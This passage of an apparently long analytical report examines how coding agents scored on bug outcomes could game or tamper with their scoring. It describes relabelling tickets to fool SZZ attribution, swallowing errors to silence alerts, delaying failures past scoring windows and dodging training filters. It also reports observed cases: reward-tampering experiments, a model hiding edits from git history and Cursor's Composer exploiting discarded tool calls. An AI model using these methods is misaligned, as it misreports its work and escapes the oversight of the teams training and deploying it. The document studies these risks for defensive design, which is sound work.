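The standard way to find the change that caused a bug, if nobody has recorded it, is SZZ, an algorithm that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller introduced in 2005. It identifies the commit that fixed the bug by matching commit messages to the tracker. For each line that the fix removed or altered, it looks up the most recent earlier commit that touched the line. It then discards most commits made after someone reported the bug, since they can't normally have caused it, and treats the remaining commits as possible causes. If the fix for the yen error replaces the line that multiplies the amount by 100, SZZ identifies the change in which the agent wrote that line.

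Researchers judge SZZ by its recall, the share of bug-causing changes it finds, and its precision, the share of its suspects that caused the bug. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, tested it on 1,115 fixes whose developers had named the bug-causing change in the commit message. The original algorithm had a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.39. R-SZZ, a variant that keeps only the latest suspect, had a recall of 0.57 and a precision of 0.66. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, tested six versions on 76,046 pairs of fixes and causes recorded by Linux kernel developers. All six had precision and recall between 0.40 and 0.60.

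If the original algorithm did as well on the billing service as in Rosa and colleagues' test, it would find about eight of the 12 responsible changes and wrongly flag about 13 others. R-SZZ would find about seven and wrongly flag three or four. An agent that disputes an attribution will therefore often be right, so a team can't treat every such dispute as attempted tampering.

Both tests started from known fixes, so they leave out errors in SZZ's first step, which is identifying the fixes. Lyu and colleagues cite a finding by Herbold and colleagues that half of the commits SZZ identified as bug fixes were not bug fixes, because people had mislabelled the tickets. Relabelling a ticket can therefore affect attribution as well as the bug count. If SZZ relies on the "bug" label to find fixes, it does not trace the cause of a fault that the tracker lists as a feature request.

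Agents often fix their own faults, and how they do it can also affect attribution. Suppose the billing agent leaves the faulty line in place and adds a new one before it to handle currencies without cents. Customers now get correct invoices, but SZZ has no deleted or changed line to trace. Lyu and colleagues found that about 17.5% of the Linux fixes were untraceable, nearly all because they only added lines.

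In more than 13% of the Linux cases, the responsible change and the fix had no file in common. In one example, a commit changed a constant that several files used, but the developer forgot to add a unit conversion to one of them. A later commit fixed that file, but SZZ could find no trace of the original mistake there. A currency error could easily take the same form.

Reformatting can also mislead the basic algorithm. The algorithm identifies the last commit that touched a line, even if that commit only changed the spacing, so a colleague who reformats the billing code can be blamed for the agent's error. Later variants ignore such changes.

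The agent could also exploit the date rule by marking the yen ticket as a duplicate of a two-year-old complaint about how the service displays currencies. If the scoring program uses the older ticket's date, the fault appears to predate the agent's change, and SZZ rules out that change as the cause. Both studies used fixes that developers made in ordinary work, so these methods of evasion are inferred from how the algorithm works.

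### What agents can edit

An agent's access to a tracker depends on the tools its operator connects. GitHub provides a server that lets agents use its platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside software. GitHub (2026) lists bug triage among the server's uses. GitHub (2025) combined the server's tools for creating and updating issues into one, issue_write.

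According to a copy of its specification in PolicyLayer's *issue_write*, the tool lets an agent set an issue's state, type, labels and assignees, and mark the issue as a duplicate. GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) announced that agents can also write custom fields such as priority and area. With suitable permissions, an agent can therefore make every edit in the table above.

GitHub's agentic workflows impose tighter limits. The agent needs no write access, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. It submits a request, and a separate job with its own permissions carries it out. The system blocks any kind of request that the operator has not allowed in advance, according to GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance.

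The operator can allow the agent to close issues, change their type and other fields, add or remove labels, assign or unassign people, and hide comments. The default limits are one closure and five type changes. These controls restrict the kind and number of edits but don't check whether a bug is real, so an agent that is allowed to close issues can close a valid one.

Operators can permit an agent only a few actions. A triage agent in a project hosted by Apache may post one comment and add up to three labels from a fixed list that includes "bug", "feature" and "enhancement". Its configuration does not let it close tickets, reassign them or remove labels. If it adds "feature" to a ticket a person has already labelled "bug", the ticket carries both labels, and the score depends on how the scoring program handles the conflict. If the agent labels the ticket first, its choice may be the only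 one on record.

An agent can tamper with less in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker, when it works through GitHub's workflows. GitHub lets the agent create a Jira ticket, rewrite its summary or description, comment on it and add a label. The agent can't change the ticket's status, priority, component or owner, or its links to other tickets. It could still replace "customers pay 100 times the price" with "please support yen", and a person might then reclassify the ticket in good faith. These limits apply only to this integration, so an agent with its own Jira credentials can do whatever its account allows.

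Restrictions can also make an honest agent's triage worse. As a security measure, GitHub prevents its Copilot cloud agent from seeing comments by users without write access to the repository, which most customers lack. If a customer replies that the yen error is still there, the agent won't see the reply and may conclude that the ticket is resolved.

### From a checklist to the reward function

In the experiment closest to tracker tampering, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained a language model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating. The first rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's political views, and the next for flattery. In later environments, the model had a checklist of tasks and could earn the reward by editing it to make unfinished tasks look finished. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to the code that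 calculated its reward, which no earlier stage had trained it to change.

The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In seven of those cases it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the first model to behave well in the early environments reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

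Ticking off an unfinished task is much like closing the ticket for an unfixed bug. If the result carries over to bug trackers, an agent rewarded in training for false closures might also tamper with parts of the reward channel it has never touched, and correcting its behaviour in the tracker might not remove the tendency entirely. But the researchers deliberately made cheating easy and rewarded it, so the experiment shows that the habit can spread but doesn't measure how often ordinary training would produce it.

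Later studies have found tampering in more ordinary settings. The Qwen Team saw it while training a coding agent, and Transluce saw it in everyday use. None of these studies scored an agent on a bug tracker, so they don't show how often an agent would close or relabel a valid report to protect its score.

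## Weakening alerts, logs and other monitoring

Customers can take days to report a fault, and some never do, so companies monitor their running software to learn of failures sooner. In the billing example, people opened tickets for 15 of the 20 faults. Suppose engineers opened five of those tickets in response to alerts, and no customer would have reported those faults. If the alerts never go off, nobody opens the five tickets. If the same proportion of the remaining tickets is labelled and attributed as before, the counted bugs fall from 12 to eight, and the agent's score rises from 952 to 968. A reviewer who samples the tracker for false labels won't notice the five missing faults, because they have no tickets.

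### From a failed payment to an incident

The yen error can cause a payment to fail. A customer owes 5,000 yen, the billing service asks the payment processor for 500,000, and the customer's bank refuses the charge because it exceeds the card's limit. (If the limit is high enough, the customer pays 100 times too much and the service records a success. An alert that counts errors can't catch that.)

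When the refusal comes back, the billing code writes a line to its log and adds one to its count of failed payments. A separate program, the collector, gathers and stores the logs and counts from all the servers. An alert rule regularly checks whether failed payments, as a share of all payments, exceed a threshold. If they do, the alerting system pages the engineer on call, who investigates and records an incident with a severity rating, and the scoring program reads that record.

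| Step | How the failure can disappear | What the agent needs to be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| The billing code reports the error | The code ignores the refusal and carries on (a "swallowed" error), or stops logging it | The billing code |
| The collector stores the report | The collector drops low-priority log lines, or keeps one in 100 | The collector's settings |
| The rule checks the error rate | A higher threshold, a longer averaging period, or a filter that leaves out some payments | The alert rules |
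| The alert reaches a person | A muted alert, or one sent to a channel that nobody reads | The alerting system |
| The engineer records an incident | A lower severity, or closure as a false alarm | The incident tracker |

Lowering an incident's severity is reclassification and works much as it does for a ticket. Most of the other entries are suppression.

An agent can also lower the error rate by adding successes, without hiding any errors. If 3,000 of 100,000 daily payments fail, the rate is 3%. If the service also starts counting 50,000 automated health checks a day as successful requests, the rate drops to 2%, and an alert set to fire above 2% does not go off.

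If the collector stops working altogether, the rule has no errors to count, so a broken collector looks the same as a healthy service unless the team has written another rule for missing data. This can happen without tampering. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that repair failures in live systems, includes a problem in which a scheduling mistake keeps a monitoring component from starting while a separate network fault breaks users' requests. Users can't see the monitoring fault, and the agent is supposed to recognise that the network fault matters more.

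### The agent writes the code that reports errors

A company can deny the agent access to the collector, alert rules, alerting system and incident tracker, but the agent still has to write the billing code, and that code determines which payments count as failed.

Suppose that 1.5% of payments fail on an ordinary day because of expired cards and processor timeouts, and an alert fires when errors exceed 2% of requests. The yen error makes another 1.5% of payments fail, so the true rate is 3% and the alert should fire. But the agent wrote the service to mark the invoice "payment pending" and count the request as a success when a charge exceeds the card's limit. This counts half of the errors as successes, so the reported rate stays at 1.5% and no alert fires.

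Hiding half of all errors has the same effect on the alert as doubling its threshold from 2% to 4%. But anyone who reads the alert rules can see a raised threshold, and the engineers' graphs would still show 3% of payments failing. When the code hides the errors, the threshold remains at 2% and the graph stays flat. If the code also doesn't log the refusals, an engineer who later investigates a customer's complaint will find no trace of them.

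Small faults are easier to hide from an error-rate alert than large ones. If the true error rate is r and the alert threshold is t, the code has to hide at least 1 − t/r of the errors to keep the alert from firing. With a 2% threshold, that is a third of the errors at a true rate of 3%, four-fifths at 10%, and 98% if every payment fails.

Hiding errors in this way is suppression because the product's error reports are part of the reward channel, even though the agent has edited only the product it was asked to build. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. For example, "Payment pending" would be a sensible status if the service were about to ask the customer for another card.

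As with relabelled tickets, the agent could weaken monitoring without planning to. Training that penalises alerts could teach it to handle errors silently, even if it has never modified an alert. This is an inference from how training works, and nobody has measured the effect for alerts.

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined logging in normal work by comparing 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by humans in popular open-source projects. About a fifth of the agents' pull requests (941) added, changed or removed a log statement, so agents already edit logging code routinely. In 45 of 77 projects, agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than humans did.

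The study's results don't suggest that agents avoid logging errors in particular. In 58% of the projects, agents and humans placed similar shares of their log statements in error-handling code. The larger differences were in loops and conditional branches, where humans tended to log more. But Ouatiti and colleagues counted log statements and didn't check whether the code reported failures accurately. The agents were also doing ordinary open-source work, so the results may not apply to agents that lose points for every alert.

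Telling agents to log properly may not be enough. Only 15 of the pull requests had a ticket with an instruction about logging, and the agents complied in five of those cases. Another 36 came from projects whose instruction files contained a request for more logging. The agents complied in three of those, though some agents may never have received the file.

Tests seldom catch missing log lines either, because the omission rarely makes a test fail. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to the agents' logging, and they mostly fixed the code themselves without raising the problem in review. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automated checks that block code without proper logging. Such a check could confirm that the billing code writes a log line when a bank refuses a charge, but confirming that the code also counts the payment as failed would be harder.

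### Telling noise reduction from suppression

Engineers often have good reasons to make monitoring quieter. An on-call engineer who keeps being woken by harmless events will start to ignore alerts. Suppose a billing service handles only 20 payments an hour at night. One expired card then produces a 5% error rate, so it makes sense to require at least ten failures before the alert fires. Clark and colleagues add harmless disturbances to their benchmark, such as a component that crashes and restarts by itself, because these are common in real systems.

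A deleted log line or a raised threshold is weak evidence of tampering, because log statements also change a lot in honest work. Ouatiti and colleagues cite an earlier study of open-source projects in which developers modified 20% to 45% of log statements at some point. One project in their data told agents to delete temporary debugging output before submitting code.

The best evidence that an edit hasn't weakened an alert is that a real failure still triggers it. The team can run a copy of the service, make 3% of its payments fail, and check that the alert fires both before and after the edit. If the edit only changes a threshold, replaying stored telemetry from past incidents takes less work. Replaying doesn't work for a change to the billing code, because the stored telemetry came from the old code.

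This test can also expose honest mistakes. Suppose expired cards account for 1% of payments and timeouts for 0.5%. An engineer stops counting expired cards as errors, which is reasonable because the billing service can't renew them. The usual error rate falls to 0.5%. The yen error then raises it to exactly 2%, but the alert fires only above 2%, so it misses the error even though the engineer removed only harmless failures from the count. Lowering the threshold to 1% fixes this. An agent that only wants to reduce noise should accept the lower threshold.

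Retries are less clear-cut. If a payment times out and the second attempt succeeds, the customer has paid, so counting it as a success is accurate. But a rising number of retries can be an early sign of trouble. In one of Clark and colleagues' problems, a service waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retries up to 30 times. A brief overload then sets off so many retries that the service stays overloaded after the cause is gone. A team can reasonably stop paging people about individual retries, but it should keep counting them.

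Deliberately causing failures only tests for problems somebody has thought of. An agent could also write code that reports the failures used in the test and hides others. Probes run from outside the system avoid part of this problem because they don't rely on the service's own error reports.

### Reported cases

The account so far of how an agent could keep an alert silent is based on how monitoring systems work, not on observations of agents scored on alerts. There are few reported cases of agents altering logs or monitoring, and the clearest involves a record of code changes, not a production alert.

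That case appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's safety report on the model. During internal testing, an earlier version of the model found a way to edit files that it had no permission to edit. It then took steps to keep those edits out of the change history in git, the version-control tool that records who changed what. Doing the same in the billing example would interfere with attribution, because SZZ and similar methods can't trace a fault to a change that is missing from the history.

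Anthropic found that earlier versions of the model took an action they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. It found no clear case in the final model. The figure covers all kinds of concealment, so the rate for altered histories alone must be lower. But it includes only the cases Anthropic noticed, and Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher where a cover-up is a more obvious option. Anthropic believes the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own.

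In separate work on simulated deployments, Anthropic's researchers observed agents altering records and hiding a code change. They were looking for situations in which an agent's failure would do harm, so their examples are weak evidence of how often agents do these things.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists "disabling monitoring systems" as an example of severity-3 misbehaviour, meaning something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, had GPT-6 Astra redo the final turn of each with simulated tools, and used another model to look for misbehaviour. That second model flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts (0.063%) at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 (0.135%) for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

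Those totals also include other offences, such as deleting data without permission, and OpenAI gives no separate count for disabled monitoring. Even if all 34 cases had involved disabled monitoring, the flagged rate would be only 0.063%. None of the four examples OpenAI describes involves it. In the closest one, the user asked for an emergency deployment from an unreviewed branch, and the model rewrote a safeguard that would have blocked the deployment. Redoing a single turn also gives a model little chance to hide a failure that would appear only once its code was running.

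Benchmarks for operations agents ask an agent to repair a broken system and then check whether the repair worked. How easily an agent could pass by tampering depends on the check. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark ITBench counts a problem as fixed when its alert clears. If an agent can edit the alert rule, it could clear the alert by raising the threshold instead of repairing the system. An older benchmark, AIOpsLab, checks that every service is up, but a billing service could be up while every payment in yen fails.

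Clark and colleagues let agents run any command on the cluster of machines that hosts the application, but they measure how many of the users' requests succeed. Muting an alert would not raise that number, but swallowing errors might if the program that sends the test requests relies on the service's own report that a payment succeeded.

Fu and colleagues designed *Incident-Arena* to be harder to fool. Agents can read metrics and logs but can't modify the stored copies. After the agent finishes, a hidden program sends fresh traffic for three minutes and checks whether the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the original trigger. The researchers ran 3,000 attempts with ten models and report no altered alerts or logs. This is only weak evidence about whether the agents would tamper with stored telemetry if they had write access.

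The agents often mistook a temporary improvement for a repair. In 756 of the failed attempts, the agent declared itself finished while the service was still outside its normal limits. Fu and colleagues also modified one task so that an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 attempts. Each time, its test of the database had succeeded just before the fault returned, so the false reports were overconfident rather than deceptive. A scoring program that relied on the agent's reports would have credited all 11 attempts, but the checks on the running system rejected them.

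## Delaying failures and avoiding being scored

A coding agent can also raise its score while every ticket, test, alert and log stays accurate. A failure may appear after the scoring window closes, the training program may drop the whole attempt from its data, or the failure may be attributed to a later change.

Delaying failures or avoiding being scored is gaming if the agent only exploits a rule about what counts toward its score. It becomes tampering when the agent alters the dates, filters or authorship records that the rule depends on.

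| How the failure escapes the score | Gaming | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| It surfaces after the window | Writing code that works at first and fails weeks later | Backdating the merge so that the window closes sooner |
| The attempt leaves the data | Making an error that the training program's filter discards | Editing the filter, or deleting the session's log |
| A later change takes the blame | Leaving a fault that only a colleague's change will expose | Rewriting the change history so that the colleague appears to have written the faulty line |

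### Faults that surface late

The billing agent has a 30-day scoring window, and people report 15 of its 20 faults (75%) within that time. If reporting times are exponential, a fault that nobody has reported yet is as likely to be reported tomorrow as it was on the first day. The share of faults reported within t days is then 1 − exp(−t/m), where m is the mean reporting time. Setting this share to 0.75 at 30 days gives m = 30 ÷ ln 4, or about 21.6 days.

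Suppose the same 20 faults do not appear until day 20. Only ten days of the window remain, and the share of faults reported in that time is 1 − exp(−10/21.6), or about 0.37, so people report about seven faults instead of 15. If the same proportion of reports is labelled and attributed as before, the counted bugs fall from 12 to about six, and the score rises from 952 to about 976. The agent gains as much as it did by relabelling six tickets, but a reviewer who checks every ticket will find nothing wrong.

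An agent can write code that fails after the scoring window without deliberately timing the failure. For example, it might copy today's exchange rates into the billing code instead of fetching them every morning. The invoices are right on the first day and slightly off after a week, and customers start to complain once the rates have moved far enough. A slow memory leak also takes time to show. Training on a 30-day score would favour such code over code that fails at once, though this is inferred from how a scoring window works, not observed in a trained agent.

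Honest engineering also delays failures, as when a team releases a new feature to 5% of its customers and extends it to the rest over several weeks so that a fault harms fewer people. Most customers then encounter the fault late in the scoring window or after it ends. The team could start the window only when the feature reaches everyone, but an agent that controls the rollout would then control when its scoring starts.

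The exponential model treats the five faults that nobody reported within 30 days as faults that would be reported later. If some of them would never have led to a ticket, reports of the faults that do get reported must arrive faster than in the model, and a 20-day delay hides fewer faults.

### How long to wait

A longer window removes most of the gain from a 20-day delay. The table shows how many of the 20 faults people report in time, under the same exponential model.

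| Scoring window | Faults that show at once | Faults that show from day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 | 7 |
| 60 days | 19 | 17 |
| 90 days | 20 | 19 |

However, how often a fault escapes depends on how much of the window is left when it appears. A fault that first appears on day 80 of a 90-day window escapes as often as one that first appears on day 20 of a 30-day window, because both appear with 10 days left.

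Real faults can take much longer to surface than those in the example. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites a finding by Cabral, Minku and colleagues that faults took between one day and more than 11 years to discover, with medians typically close to or below 90 days. If delays are exponential with a median of 90 days, a 30-day window would catch about a fifth of the faults. Cabral and colleagues consider waiting 90 days a good compromise for models that predict defects. Waiting less mislabels more faulty changes as clean, while waiting longer means the model is trained on data that no longer resembles the current project.

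Advertisers have a similar problem, because a customer may click on an advertisement today and buy weeks later. As *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) describes, a short wait gives the model fresher data but labels more clicks as "no purchase" when the purchase is still to come. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measured how much the labels reveal about eventual purchases in a set of about 16 million clicks. After 12 hours they carried 0.24 nats (a unit of information), almost half of the possible 0.53, and after 30 days they carried 0.52. The experiment used a finished dataset, so it could not measure what a model loses by waiting.

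A longer window also makes attribution harder. If the billing team merges 100 changes a month, a fault that surfaces after 90 days has about 300 later changes that could be blamed for it, compared with about 100 after 30 days. Suppose the agent writes a function that multiplies every amount by 100, and the service accepts only dollars and euros at first. On day 25, a colleague adds yen to the list of accepted currencies, and customers in Japan start to receive wrong invoices. Engineers quickly revert the colleague's change. A scoring program that counts reverts would count this one against the colleague, although the agent wrote the faulty line. SZZ would make the same mistake, because the fix altered only the currency list.

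### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor, which makes the coding editor of the same name, avoids long waits by learning from users' immediate reactions. Jackson and colleagues call this real-time reinforcement learning. They first used it to train Cursor's Tab model, then applied it to Composer, its coding agent. They wanted to train on real users because users are much harder to simulate accurately than computers.

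Each cycle starts when software in the user's editor turns interactions with the current version of Composer into signals. The system collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions, converts them into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for serious regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

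The speed matters because Jackson and colleagues want to train the model on data produced by that same model, or a nearly identical version. They expect training on an older model's data to be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. With an update every five hours, a 30-day scoring window would mean that a change was scored about 144 updates after the model made it. Composer instead receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

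Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, serving different versions to different users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users waited for a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues, who reported the test, give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to the user reactions that the training rewards, so they are weak evidence that the code improved.

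During this training, Composer learned two ways to avoid a bad score. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one on tasks where it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. Cursor now keeps the invalid calls and counts them as negative examples.

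In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This habit is harder to correct than a broken tool call because a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. But the reward never made asking another question less attractive than editing, and Jackson and colleagues say that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a fix. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, though they don't describe the change.

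Both exploits are gaming, because Composer changed neither the filter nor the reward calculation. Both were also observed in a model being trained on real users, unlike the late-failure example above. In the billing example, such exploits become attractive when the penalty is high. At 40 points per bug, a change that the agent expects to be faulty scores −14 points on average (10 minus 60% of 40), while an attempt that never enters the data scores zero. If the agent could recognise all 20 faulty changes and get them dropped, its score would rise from 520 to 800.

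### How discarded attempts affect training

An agent can learn to make broken calls even if the training program discards them. Discarded calls earn no reward, so training doesn't reinforce them directly, but it probably makes the alternatives less likely. When Composer genuinely attempts a hard task and fails, training lowers the probability of that attempt. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so the other responses, including the broken call, become more likely.

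Experiments on answers that exceed a length limit show a similar effect. Reinforcement learning usually cuts off answers at a fixed length, and penalizing those answers can punish sound reasoning just because it is long. *DAPO* (2025) reports that leaving them out of the update made training more stable and improved the results. The paper also proposes an alternative, a length penalty added to the normal reward.

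The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared ways of handling cut-off answers while training a model on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When the Skywork team excluded these answers completely, the model's finished answers became more accurate, but the share of cut-off answers rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. The team calls this a form of reward hacking. When the team scored cut-off answers as failures, overall accuracy rose and answers became shorter. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, which cuts off few answers, the models were equally accurate. The final training recipe counts cut-off answers as failures.

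A model's accuracy on the answers it finishes can rise even as it solves fewer problems. Suppose it finishes 60 of 100 answers and gets half of them right, for 30 correct answers. After more training, it finishes only 40 and gets 60% of those right, for 24 correct answers. Similarly, a coding agent that gets its worst changes dropped would show fewer bugs per scored change without writing better code.

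The same pattern appears in training on code. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the more cut-off answers they left out of training, the faster answers grew longer and the closer they came to the length limit. Leaving out 30% of the cut-off answers had nearly the same effect on growth as leaving out all of them. When they left out all of them, performance rose quickly and then dropped. They got better final results by leaving out only a fraction of the cut-off answers, and none that were wrong or stuck in a repetition.

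Excluding such answers sometimes helps. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that it did in the early stages of mathematics training, when the limit was short and penalties added a lot of noise. In the last stage, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model did better without the exclusion because it learned to be more concise. A filter can also do damage when the model isn't exploiting anything. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good answers were too long, so the filter discarded most of the data and the model stopped improving. The loss, which engineers watch during training, didn't reveal the cause. The team raised the length limit so that the model could finish its answers.

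### When real users catch a cheat

Jackson and colleagues argue that Cursor's training system is easier for a model to exploit than a simulated one, but that the model will find it harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want working software. The researchers argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model, and every attempted exploit serves as a bug report for the training system.

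This argument works for failures that the user notices soon. A developer who asks for a new button and gets a broken page will complain or undo the edit within minutes. But the developer would probably miss the yen error. They try an invoice in dollars, see the right amount and ask for the next feature. The first customer to pay in yen may be overcharged weeks later, and the complaint goes to the company's support team instead of the editor.

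Cursor's other measurements have the same gap. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how the company tests changes to the software around its models. One measure is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For another, a language model judges from the user's replies whether the user was satisfied. Heule and Katz regard a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and an error report pasted into the chat as a reliable sign of failure. Until somebody discovers the yen error, it counts as a success by both measures, because the faulty line stays in the codebase and the developer moves on.

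Users' reactions also have to reach the training program. In the tool-call exploit, the user could see that the task had failed, but the program was already set to discard the example. Jackson and colleagues found the question-asking habit through their own monitoring, and they don't credit user complaints with revealing either exploit. Their examples show that an attentive training team can catch a cheat, but they don't show that users' reactions will expose one.

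Most user reactions are also hard to interpret. In the Qwen Team's recorded sessions, described in *The Verification Horizon*, a judge model rated 76.6% of users' reactions as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. The team told the judge to choose "neutral" when in doubt, and users seldom praise an agent. The neutral group therefore contains both good code and code whose faults nobody noticed.

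Cursor expects to train on longer tasks in future, with users returning every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think user feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That feedback would catch faults that appear when the user tries the whole feature, but not a fault that appears only when a customer pays in yen.

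### The OpenHands critic

A team from two universities and OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, tried to learn from what happened to agents' code in pull requests. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a model that reads a record of an agent's work and predicts whether the work succeeded. A training team can use the prediction as a reward or to choose the best of several attempts.

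Wang and colleagues divided 38,241 conversations into about 152,000 segments. A segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished. Their main measure of success is code survival:

survival of a segment = (lines from its commits that remain in the final merged diff) ÷ (all lines its commits added or modified)

The merged diff is the set of changes that enters the main branch. If a segment's commits contain 100 new lines and a reviewer rewrites 30 of them before the merge, the segment's survival is 0.7. Credit for a merged pull request, by contrast, is the same for every segment that contributed to it, even if someone later replaced all of that segment's code.

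Only about 4% of segments had a survival score, and 6% had a label showing whether their pull request was merged. Wang and colleagues gave a segment no survival score when they could not clearly match a commit to it. To learn from segments without either outcome, they had OpenAI's o3 label each segment for up to 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user, and trained the critic to predict both these features and success.

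A critic's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks had an AUC of 0.48 for merged pull requests and 0.45 for code survival, no better than guessing. The best critic trained on real outcomes reached 0.69 for code survival, so it still misranked about three in ten pairs. Some other critics trained on real outcomes did little better than guessing.

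Training on real outcomes nevertheless helped the critic choose between attempts on SWE-bench, where tests decide success. Wang and colleagues tested this on tasks where some of eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Random selection found a successful attempt 57.9% of the time, the benchmark-trained critic 45.6%, and the best critic trained on code survival 73.8%. The researchers also fine-tuned a coding model on segments whose code had all survived. The model then solved 50.4% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 46.6% before training and 46.2% after training on randomly chosen segments.

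However, code survival is measured only up to the merge. If the yen error reaches the main branch intact, the segment scores 1, and a complaint the next day doesn't change that. In the team's data, careless work seems to have little effect on outcomes at this stage. On SWE-bench, attempts with insufficient testing succeeded 21 percentage points less often than others. In the real-world data, the difference was one point and not statistically significant. Segments in which the agent took risky actions without permission even did five points better than others. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effects in real-world data to noise and to the difficulty of assigning credit across a conversation. Another possible reason is that the merge comes before the consequences of poor testing appear.

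An agent trained on this measure could game it in at least two ways, though these are inferences from the formula, not observed behaviour. If a reviewer rewrites 40 of the agent's 100 lines, survival is 0.6. If the agent also adds 300 lines of routine code that no reviewer changes, survival rises to 0.9, although the reviewer has as much to correct as before. The agent could also keep its drafts uncommitted until the user has approved them, so that the corrections never appear as lost lines.

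Alternatively, an agent could avoid getting a survival score for work it expects reviewers to reject. The program links commits to segments using the messages git prints when the agent creates a commit and a line that names OpenHands as co-author. The agent could suppress the messages and omit the line. This is closer to tampering than the padding is, because it removes information used to attribute the reward. Wang and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on the critic's scores could lead to reward hacking, and they recommend that people continue to check the results.

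### Treating a missing outcome as unknown

A scoring program should treat a missing outcome as unknown, not as a success. If 85 of the billing agent's 100 changes have no bug report after 30 days, the records don't show that all 85 are sound. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) notes a similar problem in advertising, where the absence of a purchase can mean either that the customer will never buy or that they haven't bought yet. Assuming that they never will makes an advertisement look worse than it is. Assuming that a change with no bug report will never get one makes the agent look better than it is, so the agent can benefit from the mistake.

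One remedy is to give each change a provisional score and correct it later. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a system by Ktena and colleagues that immediately labels every click "no purchase" and adds a corrected copy to the training data if the customer buys. A team could similarly credit a coding agent when its change is merged and add a negative example if a bug report arrives, even months later. But the model would have changed many times between writing the code and being trained on the correction, a problem that Cursor's short cycle avoids.

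The team could also estimate how many faults have yet to surface and have the scoring program deduct points for them immediately. In the billing example, five of the 85 changes without a report are faulty, so the program would deduct points from each for a roughly 6% chance of a fault. But if the faults start to show only on day 20, about 13 of 93 such changes are faulty, or 14%, and a program that still uses 6% deducts less than half of what it should. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, a similar correction closed only part of the gap between early and final labels, even though an advertisement can't adapt to the length of the window.

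To keep the estimate up to date, the team could follow a random tenth of the changes for a year while training on early scores for all of them. The team must hide from the agent which changes are in the sample. A tenth of 100 changes would contain only about two faults, so the team would need to combine many scoring periods to detect a shift towards late failures.

User reactions need similar treatment. The Qwen Team's best-performing method learns preferences only from reactions that the judge rated positive or negative. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on all five of the team's benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where the model solved 59.8% of tasks instead of 54.2%. But the method still trains the model to imitate the agent's work in rounds with neutral reactions, so the model can copy a fault that no user noticed.

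The training program should not ignore attempts whose outcome is unknown, because Composer exploited a rule that did so. If the agent can cause an outcome to go missing, for example by making a broken tool call, counting the attempt as a failure removes the benefit. If something else is the cause, such as a crashed server, a penalty would be unfair, and the team can run the task again. The team should limit the number of reruns, because an agent that can provoke a crash could otherwise restart every attempt that was going badly.

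## Separating the agent's permissions from its scoring system

Even careful rules for missing outcomes don't help if the agent can edit the tickets and dates they rely on. The most direct protection is to remove that access. As a design rule, no account, token or key that the agent can use may have write access to anything that determines its score. This includes keys the agent finds in a log file as well as those its operator gave it.

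The rule has to exempt the product itself. The billing agent's code should affect its score, because the score is meant to reward better code. The rule applies to everything between the running software and the final score, but permissions can't fully protect telemetry, because the agent writes the code that reports errors.

### Who may change what

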